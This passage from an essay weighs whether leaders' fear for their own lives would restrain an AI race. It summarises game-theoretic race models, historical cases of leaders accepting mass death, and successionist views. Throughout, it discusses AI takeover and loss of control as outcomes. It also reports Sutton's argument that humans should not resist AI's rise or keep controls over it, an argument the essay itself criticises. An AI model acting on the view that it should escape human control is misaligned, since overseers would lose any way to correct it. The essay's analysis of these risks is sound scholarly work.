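- In the cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. These cases have probability 1/n, so the team loses ε/n.

Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ / (e · n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Two teams with μ = 1 and enmity 1 choose a safety level of one half and so run a 50% risk of disaster. At enmity 0.5 they take every precaution and the risk is zero. Five teams at enmity 1 run an 80% risk. A low μ, which means that recklessness counts for more than talent, also makes things worse: with μ = 0.5, two teams at enmity 1 run a 75% risk (arithmetic).

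The loss of ε/n represents a team's fear of its own AI. This fear keeps the safety level above zero, but it weakens as the number of teams, n, grows, because a team has reason to fear its own AI only if it expects to win. For example, if five teams are equally matched, any one of them will probably never launch the system whose safety it is deciding on.

The race leaves every team worse off. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity 1, each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions. But a team that took full precautions alone would win only one time in eight, and its expected payoff would fall to 0.125. Its precautions would also do little for its own safety, because they would reduce the overall risk of disaster only from 50% to 44% (arithmetic).

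Enmity drives the race in this model. Leaders who wanted only to stay alive, and expected to live as well under a rival's successful AI as under their own, would have enmity 0 and take every precaution. A ruler who expects a victorious rival to depose and execute them is just as selfish but has an enmity close to 1.

### How the follower limits the leader's caution

The result changes if every team knows every team's capability. Let Δ be the lead of the best team over the second. Capability and precautions count on the same scale, so the front team can take up to Δ more precaution than the follower and still win. If the front team chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it only by dropping to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the follower, while letting the front team win is worth s(1 − e). The follower gives up the chase when the two are equal:

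s − Δ = s(1 − e), and therefore s = Δ / e

If the front team were any more careful, the follower would cut its precautions and overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the front team's safety level is 0.3, so it runs a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.3 instead, the same lead lets it take every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity and mention differing levels only as a possible refinement. But the e in this formula is the follower's, because the formula comes from the follower's choice, so the front team's enmity doesn't affect the result. Whatever safety level the follower picks, the front team can win with a higher one, so even a front team with no enmity toward its rival prefers to stay ahead.

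Two leaders could therefore be equally selfish, equally afraid of their own AI and equally far ahead, and still run very different risks. If the follower could accept one leader's victory but would find the other's as bad as a disaster, the second leader would have to take far more risk to stay ahead. A government would face this pressure if its rivals expected it to conquer or humiliate them. In a race, who leads matters even if all leaders have the same fears, and so does the follower's character, since a hostile or frightened follower would push any leader into danger.

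The model has a limitation that favours racing. At enmity 1, it treats a disaster that kills everyone as no worse than a rival's success, and at lower enmity as only somewhat worse. Many people would consider extinction far worse than coming second.

### When a pause is in both sides' interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let a catastrophe be many times worse than losing. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Four quantities determine what they do:

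- **Capability gap (Δ):** how far the front-runner is ahead of the other state.
- **Winner's advantage (W):** how much a state loses by coming second, from 0 to 1. It does the work of enmity in the older model.
- **Cost of uncontrolled AI (C):** how bad a catastrophe is for each state, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It can be larger than 1.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ):** how easily luck can hand victory to the weaker side.

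If the winner's system is safe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. In a catastrophe, both get −C. The system is completely safe if the winner paused, but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner raced. Roussel and colleagues chose this figure from a wide range of opinion, basing it on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of such disasters.

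They find four possible situations, which they call worlds. In Safe Harmony both states pause. In Preemption both race, even if they know this may end in ruin. In Trust both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears the other will cheat. In Subversion the front-runner pauses, because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking.

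The paper's formulas show how bad a catastrophe must be for each world to appear. The table gives the values of C when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). In that case, racing while the other side pauses is worth 0.15 of capability (calculated from the formulas).

| Lead, and chance of winning if both sides do the same | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
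|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (50%) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 (73%) | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 (88%) | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 (95%) | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

A leader with cost C would accept a risk of up to 1/(1 + C) to win rather than lose for certain. When the two sides are level, leaders who would accept a risk of about 40% or more to avoid defeat race whatever the other side does, and those who would not accept even 10% always pause. Leaders in between pause only if they trust the rival to pause too (arithmetic). So self-interest can produce a moratorium, but only between leaders who are frightened enough, and the model doesn't measure how frightened real leaders are.

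Fear restrains the laggard less than the front-runner. When the front-runner leads by 0.3, the laggard has a 5% chance of winning if both pause, and racing raises this to 18%. The laggard would cause a catastrophe only if it won and its system then failed, so the risk it creates by racing works out to under 3%. A laggard may think racing worthwhile even if it considers a catastrophe three times as bad as a safe win is good. A perfectly cautious front-runner can therefore still face danger from a rival who is also acting in self-interest.

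A smaller prize makes pausing easier. With W at 0.7 and the two sides level, a joint pause becomes possible at a C of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Greater uncertainty about who would win has much the same effect. Assuming a more dangerous race makes a joint pause easier but a lone pause harder, because the model ties danger to speed. If racing carried a 30% risk, a joint pause would become possible at a C of 0.6, but a state level with its rival would pause alone only at a C of 21 instead of 8.9 (arithmetic).

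Roussel and colleagues think governments' view of the danger is moving in the right direction. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls, AI safety summits and the founding of safety institutes. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and none of it measures C for the people who would decide. The paper is a preprint. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a call for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

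### When the catastrophe cancels out

The finance scholar David Tan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In the model by Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two players each have to decide when to launch an advanced AI. The system is worth V to the world and costs I to launch. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. If it is safe, the player who comes second gets a share S of its value. The payoffs are:

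launching first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares them. Launching first is the better choice whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large the catastrophe is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

A player who counted the catastrophe in full, and launched only if the expected result was positive, would wait until V exceeded (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). He calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, where players launch although they expect to lose. With a 15% risk of catastrophe, no share for the loser, and damage 100 times the launch cost, players launch once the system is worth 1.2 times the launch cost, although the expected result is positive only above 18.8 times. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the second threshold rises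 to 178 times and the first stays at 1.2 (arithmetic).

The probability of failure still has some effect, since a leader whose system fails wins no prize. Increasing that probability from 15% to 50% raises the launch threshold from 1.2 to 2. But this effect doesn't come from fear of death, since it would be the same if a failed system merely stopped working.

Tan assumes that both players would lose the same amount in a catastrophe and leaves other cases for later work. The cancellation does not seem to need that assumption, because each player's loss appears on both sides of that player's own comparison. A leader terrified of dying and one who hardly cares would therefore launch at the same point. The strong self-interest claim would then be right that all leaders are equally careful, but wrong that fear makes them careful.

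Leaders in the model can behave differently if they think one side builds safer systems than the other. The advantage of launching first then includes the term D(π_self − π_rival), which Tan calls the saviour premium. A leader who trusts their own engineers more than the rival's sees launching as a way to prevent a catastrophe, and has more reason to hurry if the catastrophe would be worse. If such a leader puts their own risk at 15% and the rival's at 25%, and the loss from a catastrophe is ten times the cost of a launch, they would launch even a system with no economic value (arithmetic). Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Altman, who have each justified competing by the need for a more responsible builder. By the same formula, a leader who thinks the rival is more careful has a reason to hold back, but few leaders are likely to think so.

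Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself. It might persuade leaders that D is larger than they had thought, but the size of D doesn't affect their choice. If there is a saviour premium, a larger D would speed them up. Hinton expects a shock on the scale of Chernobyl to bring most of the world's leaders to their senses. In this model, the shock would help only if it led them to change what each stood to win or lose, for example by treaty.

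### Does one side's restraint lower the total risk?

The two papers disagree mainly about what happens when one side holds back. In Tan's comparison, the rival then launches at the same moment with an equally dangerous system, so restraint affects only who gets the prize. In the moratorium model, the state that pauses may still win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. One side's pause cuts the total risk from 15% to 12% when the two sides are level, and to under 3% (arithmetic) when the front-runner pauses with a lead of 0.3. Fear of its own AI can therefore still restrain the front-runner, because holding back makes it safer.

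A small change to Tan's model connects the two results. Suppose that if a leader holds back, the rival launches an equally dangerous system with probability r, and otherwise nobody launches. The leader's launch then adds risk only when the rival would not have launched, so the leader weighs only a fraction 1 − r of the expected loss from catastrophe against launching. In the example above, where the loss from a catastrophe is 100 times the cost of launching, the threshold for launching is 1.2 if the rival is certain to launch, 2.9 if there is a 10% chance that it won't, 10 if there is a 50% chance, and 18.8 if it is certain not to (arithmetic). Self-interest therefore restrains leaders to the extent that they believe holding back will prevent a launch.

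Delay has a similar effect, because in Tan's model a system becomes safer the longer its makers work on it. If one leader's restraint delayed the launch by a year and so lowered the risk from 15% to 13.5%, the threshold would also be 2.9. The catastrophe drops out of the leader's calculation completely only if restraint neither prevents nor delays the launch.

Tan explains the difference partly by timing. In models that favour cooperation, leaders are choosing whether to start a race, while in his the race is under way and it is too late to prevent the rival from accelerating. Both results could then be right at different times, since leaders might restrain each other while superintelligence is still years away, then stop when each thinks the other is about to finish.

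Each model also rests on assumptions that favour its result. In the moratorium model, a pause removes the whole risk, the years lost to it don't count against it, and it is a single choice that neither side can reverse. Tan assumes in the main results that the loser gets almost nothing. This is a common belief, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Trump's version of it, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence, and others who think spies would soon take away any advantage. If a defeated state would keep its nuclear weapons and copy the winner's system within a year, a selfish leader has much less reason to gamble.

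Tan's remedies make the two payoffs less alike. One is a large deposit that a developer would lose for launching a system without a safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. Only the side that launched would bear this loss. For the players to be as careful as is best for them jointly, the deposit must be twice the loss that the catastrophe would cause each of them, which Tan accepts is impossible if the catastrophe is extinction. The other remedy is a promise to share the winnings. In the example with a 15% risk and a catastrophe loss 100 times the launch cost, the loser would need a guaranteed share of about 48% (arithmetic).

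A leader with a rival would probably still fear some AI failures. If a misaligned system would depose its maker but leave foreign governments alone, a leader could avoid that loss by letting the rival build it instead. Rivalry weakens fear most when the catastrophe would kill everyone wherever it started, which is the case that worries people most, because the leader would die whichever side built the system.

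### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

The debate is often about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* defines this in the usual way, as a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the AI race were like this, no assurance from a rival would make restraint worthwhile. In a trust dilemma, each side does best to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. Fear of their own AI could then be enough to restrain both sides, provided that each could see what the other was doing.

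Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show how one situation can turn into the other. In their model for RAND, an American research organisation, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence. If being first is worth more than the perceived cost of acceleration, both tend to accelerate. If the perceived cost is higher, cooperation becomes more stable, but both may still accelerate because neither can gain by changing course alone. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

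This puts Abraham and colleagues closer to the moratorium argument than to Tan's, because a greater fear of catastrophe does change what leaders do. But they are less hopeful about the present. They expect incentives to keep favouring acceleration until countries set up ways to coordinate based on shared knowledge of the danger. Each leader has to fear catastrophe and also know that the other fears it.

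Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, come closest to Hinton's view that everyone faces the same danger. They assume, like people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put their survival first. They conclude that states should prefer mutual restraint and race only if they think others will. They reason that a machine able to defeat a nuclear-armed superpower could also destroy the state that built it if that state lost control of it. The machine would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for rivals to keep up, and fast growth is also when loss of control is most likely in theory. Competition would then push the builder to finish before it had adequate means of control.

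The argument is strong against someone who accepts both beliefs, but it doesn't quite refute Tan. If a rival is about to launch, a state that fears losing control of its own system must fear the rival's system too, and holding back won't protect it. Katzke and Futerman therefore rely on verification, which would let each side check that the other is keeping its promise. They think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI work and be separate from the rest of the economy.

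Their argument also concerns states, whose interests can differ from their leaders'. Besides war and loss of control, they warn that the people who controlled an obedient superintelligence would gain unprecedented power at home, which would probably end liberal democracy. This danger gives a democratic state a reason not to race, but a selfish president or company head might race partly to gain that power. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that their model treats each nation as one rational actor, although a government that wants to win the next election may act against the country's long-term interest.

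Some leaders might also consider defeat as bad as death. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable, an attitude like that of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In the moratorium model, such officials have a C close to zero. Two such leaders would race at parity even though both fully understood that the AI might kill them.

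One selfish reason for caution survives competition. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state gains from its rival losing control of a superintelligence, so each has an interest in sharing methods for keeping AI systems obedient. They note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Under Tan's formula, sharing would have a further benefit, because a leader who believed that the rival's system was as safe as their own would lose the saviour premium as a reason to launch first. Hinton's proposal for shared research requires only this shared interest. It would make each side's system safer, but it would not make either side wait to launch.

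### What a long lead changes

A long lead is the main thing that can make a leader's own fear restrain them again. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a front team can take every precaution when its lead is at least as large as the follower's enmity. In the moratorium model, a front-runner with a lead of 0.3 pauses even if the laggard races. Tan agrees that the pressure would lift if reliable monitoring confirmed that the rival could not launch for a long time. The leader could then weigh the prize against the catastrophe as if there were no race. In the example with the 15% risk, they would wait until the system was worth 18.8 times the launch cost, rather than 1.2 times.

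The lead has to be long compared with the time safety work takes. In one of the examples without rivals, a patient but selfish leader facing a 50% risk would wait about nine years for it to fall. With a two-year lead and the same rate of progress, they could cut the risk only to about 41% before the rival caught up (calculated here). They would then have to launch at that risk or let the rival launch.

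Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to stay well ahead of China so that it could use part of its lead to work on alignment when the danger was greatest. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed Washington would regard safety as an important goal. They find that the Trump administration has announced its aim of "global AI dominance" but shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

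A long lead can also provoke the rival. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state that expects a superintelligence to disarm it has reason to sabotage or attack the project before completion, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. They see only three ways to avoid this danger: the rival doesn't know what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it can still win. The last requires a close race, but a cautious leader wants a long lead so that it has time to test the system. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would go to war over something that still sounds like science fiction, though they think it might if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

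Even without an attack, a laggard who learns that the leader is nearly ready may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan calls this "breakout" and expects it at the end of a race that monitoring had kept calm. Caution would not protect the leader, since the laggard's system could kill them both.

Knowing the size of the lead helps some leaders and harms others. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity 1, the average risk of disaster is 50% if nobody knows anyone's capability and 67% if everybody knows everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues call such information a hazard. A leader who is far ahead still benefits from it, because any lead above 0.5 makes the informed race safer than the uninformed one, but a lead that large occurs in only a quarter of races (arithmetic). In the rest, the teams learn that they are close and cut their precautions. At low enmity, a race is still safest when nobody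 knows any team's capability, but it can be safer for everyone to know every team's capability than for each team to know only its own.

How much risk a leader takes depends on how far ahead they think they are. Suppose a front team is 0.8 ahead of a follower with enmity 1. It could hold the risk of disaster to 20% and still win. If it wrongly believes its lead is 0.2, it will run a risk of 80% (arithmetic), even though it fears its own AI just as much.

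Such mistakes are easy to make. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and estimates of what systems can do are often wrong. Leaders may also suspect that spies have already passed their best methods to the rival. Rendall and colleagues add that technology companies, which have better information than the public and an interest in competition, have promoted the idea that China is racing to superintelligence. In their judgement, China does not yet seem to be doing so, but an American sprint could convince Beijing that it must. A leader in Washington who was years ahead might then cut precautions to beat a rival who was not racing, and so provoke a close race.

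## Do all leaders put their own survival first?

In the models of acceptable risk and of races, leaders can differ in age, patience and hostility to a rival, but they all basically want to stay alive and keep what they have. Real people sometimes want other things more. A leader might put a religious or political cause above their own life, or hate a rival so much that they would rather everyone be ruined than the rival win. They might not mind AI replacing humanity. Or they might want to build the most important machine in history, or just to watch it arrive, badly enough to risk dying from it.

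The self-interest claim relies only on leaders caring about their own survival, and even a ruler who would let millions of people die can be extremely careful with their own life. A leader who accepted their own death when they could have gone on living and ruling would count against the claim.

### Three men who seemed ready for mass death

On 19 March 1945, with American troops already across the Rhine, Hitler ordered the destruction of all transport, communications, industry and supplies in Germany that the enemy might use. The order gave the military reason of damaging the enemy's striking power. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, recorded another reason in a letter to Hitler ten days later. He reminded Hitler that he had said the nation would be lost too if the war was lost, and that there was no need to consider what Germans would need to survive. Speer later had good reason to present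 himself as the man who saved German industry, but he sent this letter to Hitler, who would have known whether the quotation was accurate.

Hitler killed himself six weeks after the order. When he gave it, he could expect only death or capture, so he had almost nothing to lose from shared ruin. His behaviour in March 1945 is poor evidence of what he would have risked in 1938, when he had a great deal to lose. It does suggest that a leader facing certain defeat can stop caring what happens to everyone else, and this could happen even to a leader who had been cautious until then. Speer and many officers, officials and factory managers obstructed the order. A leader who relied on obedient AI systems would have fewer people who could obstruct such an order.

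Mao may have put a cause ahead of his own survival. On 18 November 1957, he told a meeting of communist parties in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or even half, but that imperialism would be gone, the whole world would become socialist, and the population would recover in time. He offered these figures as the worst case, in answer to a foreign statesman who thought a nuclear war would destroy all of humanity, and said in the same speech that China wanted peace. China had no nuclear weapons until 1964, so he also had a motive to sound unafraid of them.

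Mao treated other people's deaths as acceptable. He didn't say he expected to die too, and in October 1969, when the Chinese leadership feared a Soviet attack, he left Beijing for Wuhan.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a world war was coming and that his followers would survive it. The Tokyo court that sentenced him to death in 2004 found that he had ordered the attack to disrupt a police raid he expected. Two months after the attack, the police found him hiding in the sect's compound.

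None of the three gave up a life in power that he could have kept. Fidel Castro came closer in his letter to Moscow during the Cuban missile crisis. People die for causes every year, but the leaders who send them seldom die with them. Mao and Asahara show a different weakness in the self-interest claim, because both spoke of a catastrophe that many people would survive. A leader who expected to survive an AI disaster in a bunker, or thought that history or God would protect them, could value their own life highly and still accept an enormous risk to everyone else.

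### When a rival's victory is worse than ruin

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, enmity (e) has a maximum of 1, at which a leader considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model is easy to extend to leaders who consider it worse. Suppose a leader must either launch a system with a risk x of disaster or let a rival launch one that is sure to work. Launching is worth 1 − x to the leader and standing aside is worth 1 − e, so the leader launches whenever x is less than e. A leader with an enmity of 0.5 would therefore accept a risk of up to 50%, and one with an enmity above 1 would launch even a system that was certain to fail.

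How enmity affects the whole race depends on what the teams know about capability. With two teams, μ = 1 and nobody's capability known, doubling enmity from 1 to 2 raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 75% (calculated). If each team knows the other's capability, the same increase does not change the risk, because at enmity 1 the team that is behind is already willing to drop every precaution.

David Althaus, who researches the danger from malicious and fanatical people in power, writes in *David Althaus's Shortform* that fanatics may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on "wrongdoers", a category that can include everyone outside the ideology. Such a belief could produce hatred this strong, and someone who held it might consider a rival's peaceful success intolerable. But someone can want others to suffer without being willing to die with them. Even a leader with enmity above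 1 has as much reason as anyone else to fear their own AI if no rival is near success.

### How common such leaders are

Leaders willing to die for a cause or out of hatred seem to be uncommon, but nobody can say precisely how uncommon, and the historical record can't show that there are none. Several dozen people have been able to order a nuclear strike since 1945, and none has brought on their own death by doing so. If there had been sixty of them, and each had a one in twenty chance of being willing to die, there would be about a 5% chance that all sixty were unwilling. The real proportion could be higher than one in twenty, since a willing leader might never have had an occasion to act.

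Some people who don't put their own survival first probably never reach power. Rising to the top of a state or a large company usually takes decades, and someone who doesn't mind dying is less likely to last that long. They also need allies, most of whom want to live.

Other kinds of selection work in the opposite direction. The public mostly knows the few founders who staked everything on one company and won, not the many who lost, and winning may have taught them that large gambles succeed. People who think AI could kill everyone, and who mind this very much, are also less likely to start a company that builds it and more likely to leave one. Those who stay will tend to think the danger is small, believe they can reduce it, or mind it less. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these applies to a given leader.

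### Leaders who would accept replacement by AI

Successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, would remove part of the motive that the self-interest claim relies on. One of its best-known advocates is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and reward. In *Richard Sutton*, he told Patel that succession to AI, or to humans enhanced by it, is inevitable, and gave a four-step argument. He said that no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power over time.

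Even if every step is right, the argument shows only that succession will happen. Sutton approves of it for other reasons. He told Patel that he is open to change because humanity's record is far from perfect, and that people should be proud of bringing about a great transition in the universe. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) says that people should embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports him calling the outcome an "unalloyed good".

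Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, bases his approval of an AI successor to humanity on what that successor is like. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him defining a "worthy successor" as an entity with more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and moral value than all of humanity. About 100 guests attended a symposium on the idea in San Francisco in June 2025. According to a Wired report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Faggella thinks the "moral aim" of advanced AI should be to create a mind so wise that you would "gladly prefer" that it decide the future of life.

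A successionist can therefore be afraid of misaligned AI. Suppose a company builds a system to cure cancer, and the system gives everyone cancer so that it can run more trials. That system might be far more capable than people and still have none of the wisdom or moral value that Faggella asks for. In an interview with Wright (2026), Faggella discussed succession scenarios to avoid. Sutton also grants that succession could turn out well or badly, and says any change should be voluntary.

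The economist Robin Hanson has a looser standard. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals but indulge their descendants, and that future AIs are humanity's descendants because they inherit its culture. But he too prefers some descendants to others, favoring those who inherit more from us and do the least harm to other descendants.

How far successionism weakens a leader's caution depends on how many possible successors they would welcome. A leader who only wants to live longer would accept up to a 33% risk of AI takeover if success would extend their remaining 40 years to 60. If they also considered half of all AI takeovers as good as success, that limit would double to 67%. If they welcomed only one takeover in ten, it would rise to just 37%, leaving them nearly as cautious as a leader who only wants to live.

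But they may be much less willing to keep control. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued in a talk that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and that humans should not resist the rise of AI. A leader who agreed might strongly want to avoid an unworthy successor, yet object to the controls that would let people stop one. If they gave up those controls before they knew what the system valued, they would have no way to correct a mistake.

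### Successionism among people with power

Neither Sutton nor Faggella runs a leading AI project. Google co-founder Larry Page is an example with more power, if the reports about him are right. Elon Musk has said that Page called him a "speciesist" for putting humans above machines when they argued about AI. The physicist Max Tegmark, who says he witnessed one such argument, gives a similar account. Both describe remarks at a party, and Musk had become a competitor by the time he told the story. Page stopped running Google's parent company day to day in 2019, but he and Sergey Brin still hold most of the shareholders' votes.

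Musk's position, or at least his language, has shifted. In August 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for a digital superintelligence, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", as quoted in Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). The psychologist Geoffrey Miller and the AI critic Gary Marcus took this as an endorsement of replacing humanity, as did Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026).

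Musk's other statements make that reading uncertain. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) noted that he still has concerns about safety. According to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026), he said in a podcast interview of 1 December that he wanted both humanity and AI to thrive. In February, the blogger thezvi concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk would be content as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. He also called Musk an unreliable narrator, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single post.

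Outright successionists seem to be a minority among AI company staff. The journalist Jasmine Sun told Qureshi about someone whose bigger worry was that humans, "the monkeys", would still be in charge after AI surpassed them, but she did not think this view was common in the laboratories. Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that an employee of a large AI company saw no alternative to rule by a superintelligence, which he hoped would be benevolent. He did not prefer this outcome, and his greatest fear was that everyone might die.

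A leader who wanted to hand power to a benevolent AI would also have to make sure that it was benevolent. Amodei calls turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea" in a statement that thezvi quotes in *Being Against Handoverism*.

The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of the whole movement, thinks the word "successionism" draws attention away from a larger group. According to *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026), many people in Silicon Valley want a new kind of being to replace humanity, but want to become that being themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. They reject successionism and want AI that obeys them. If Torres is right, these people have an especially strong selfish reason to avoid misaligned AI, because they could lose a very long life. Hope for such a life could also lead them to accept a high risk to get it, as Bostrom's calculation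 shows.

### Glory and the wish to be there

At the launch of his company's Grok 4 model in July 2025, Elon Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity. He added that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". He said this in passing, but the preference is coherent, and a leader who holds it has something to gain from launching an AI even if it turns out to be bad for humanity.

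Curiosity can make a leader accept noticeably more risk without making them accept certain death. If seeing the launch were worth five years of ordinary life to the leader with the 33% limit, whatever happened afterwards, that limit would rise to 42%. They would accept certain death only if seeing the launch were worth all 40 of their remaining years (arithmetic).

Wanting to see advanced AI arrive also limits how long a leader will wait. Musk turned 55 in 2026 and could wait ten years for better safety methods with a good chance of still seeing the result, but he could not wait the 64 years that would be best for humanity's survival in the example with a 50% starting risk. Resignation can have a similar effect, because someone who thinks AI is coming anyway can fear it and still see no reason to miss it. Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* reported that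 Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that since AI cannot realistically be stopped, it is better to keep building it and hope for the best. In the same interview he said that his feelings about AI had gone "from exhilaration to terror".

A leader who wants glory is less reckless in one respect than one who wants to watch what happens, because extinction would leave nobody to admire them. Such a leader would want people to survive, or at least an AI that kept a record of its maker. But a rival could more easily take away a place in history than the chance to watch, so in a close race the wish for glory would push a leader to hurry.

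### Malevolent and fanatical leaders

Two researchers made the fullest case for worrying about the character of those in power. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes, and that such people could do far more harm with advanced technology. They use the word "malevolent" for people with very high levels of at least some of the "Dark Tetrad" traits:

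- **Machiavellianism:** cold, calculating manipulation of others.
- **Narcissism:** an inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration.
- **Psychopathy:** a lack of empathy and remorse, often with impulsiveness and little fear.
- **Sadism:** pleasure in other people's suffering.

Most people have a little of the traits that make someone malevolent. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* uses "malevolent" only for the few who would, for example, enjoy watching torture or kill former friends to secure their power.

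The traits affect self-interest differently. A Machiavellian ruler plans ahead and trusts nobody, which should make them wary of a machine cleverer than they are. A narcissist values their own life but may be sure that they are exceptional enough to control the system. A psychopath may feel little fear, and the whole claim depends on fear. Sadism alone makes a leader more dangerous to others but not more careless about their own safety.

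The evidence that malevolent leaders are reckless with their own lives is thin. Many psychopathy questionnaires count impulsiveness as part of the trait, so a link between psychopathy and risk-taking is partly built into the measurement. Few rulers have taken such a test, so historians infer their characters from their actions, which makes it circular to explain the actions by the character. The historical examples were also chosen by starting from catastrophes, and to measure the danger, researchers would need to count the malevolent leaders who caused none. Psychopaths who control their impulses may do more harm over a lifetime than rash ones, but they are also the most likely to protect themselves.

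Althaus and co-authors later turned from personality to belief. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who are completely certain about facts and morals, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and are willing to use any means. It calls fanaticism a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800, including those under Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

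Each mark could weaken a leader's caution about AI. Certainty makes a leader less likely to listen to warnings, hatred of the enemy increases hostility between rivals, and a leader who will use any means may accept a very dangerous system if it seems likely to bring victory. A leader can have both these marks and dark traits, since *What is malevolence?* points out that dark traits are compatible with moral convictions.

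The eight-in-ten figure is about harm done to others and doesn't show how many fanatical leaders caused no atrocity. On the discussion page for *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a co-author stressed to a reader that no single factor fully explains any atrocity, and listed political and economic instability among the other causes. Another commenter cited the killing of between 500,000 and 1 million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, with Western encouragement, to argue that confident worldviews that look rational and benevolent can be dangerous too. If so, screening out obvious fanatics would not leave only careful leaders.

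### The tyrant who wants to live

The best reply to all of this is that most tyrants have guarded their own lives closely, so they would care about a machine that could kill them. Saddam Hussein had a pistol when American soldiers pulled him out of a hole in the ground in December 2003, but he surrendered without firing it. Muammar Gaddafi had promised to die a martyr in Libya, but in October 2011 rebels found him hiding in a drainage pipe. In September 2025 a live microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both in their seventies, talking about organ transplants and the chance of living to 150.

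Saddam's earlier choice is less reassuring. In March 2003 the United States gave him 48 hours to leave Iraq or face invasion, and he stayed. He may have doubted the threat, but he was also unwilling to give up his position in exchange for safety. A ruler like that would have good reason to fear an AI takeover, which would end both his life and his rule. He would have less reason for caution if a rival were about to depose him and an untested AI system were his only chance of staying in power.

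## Would a leader see the danger and be able to act on it?

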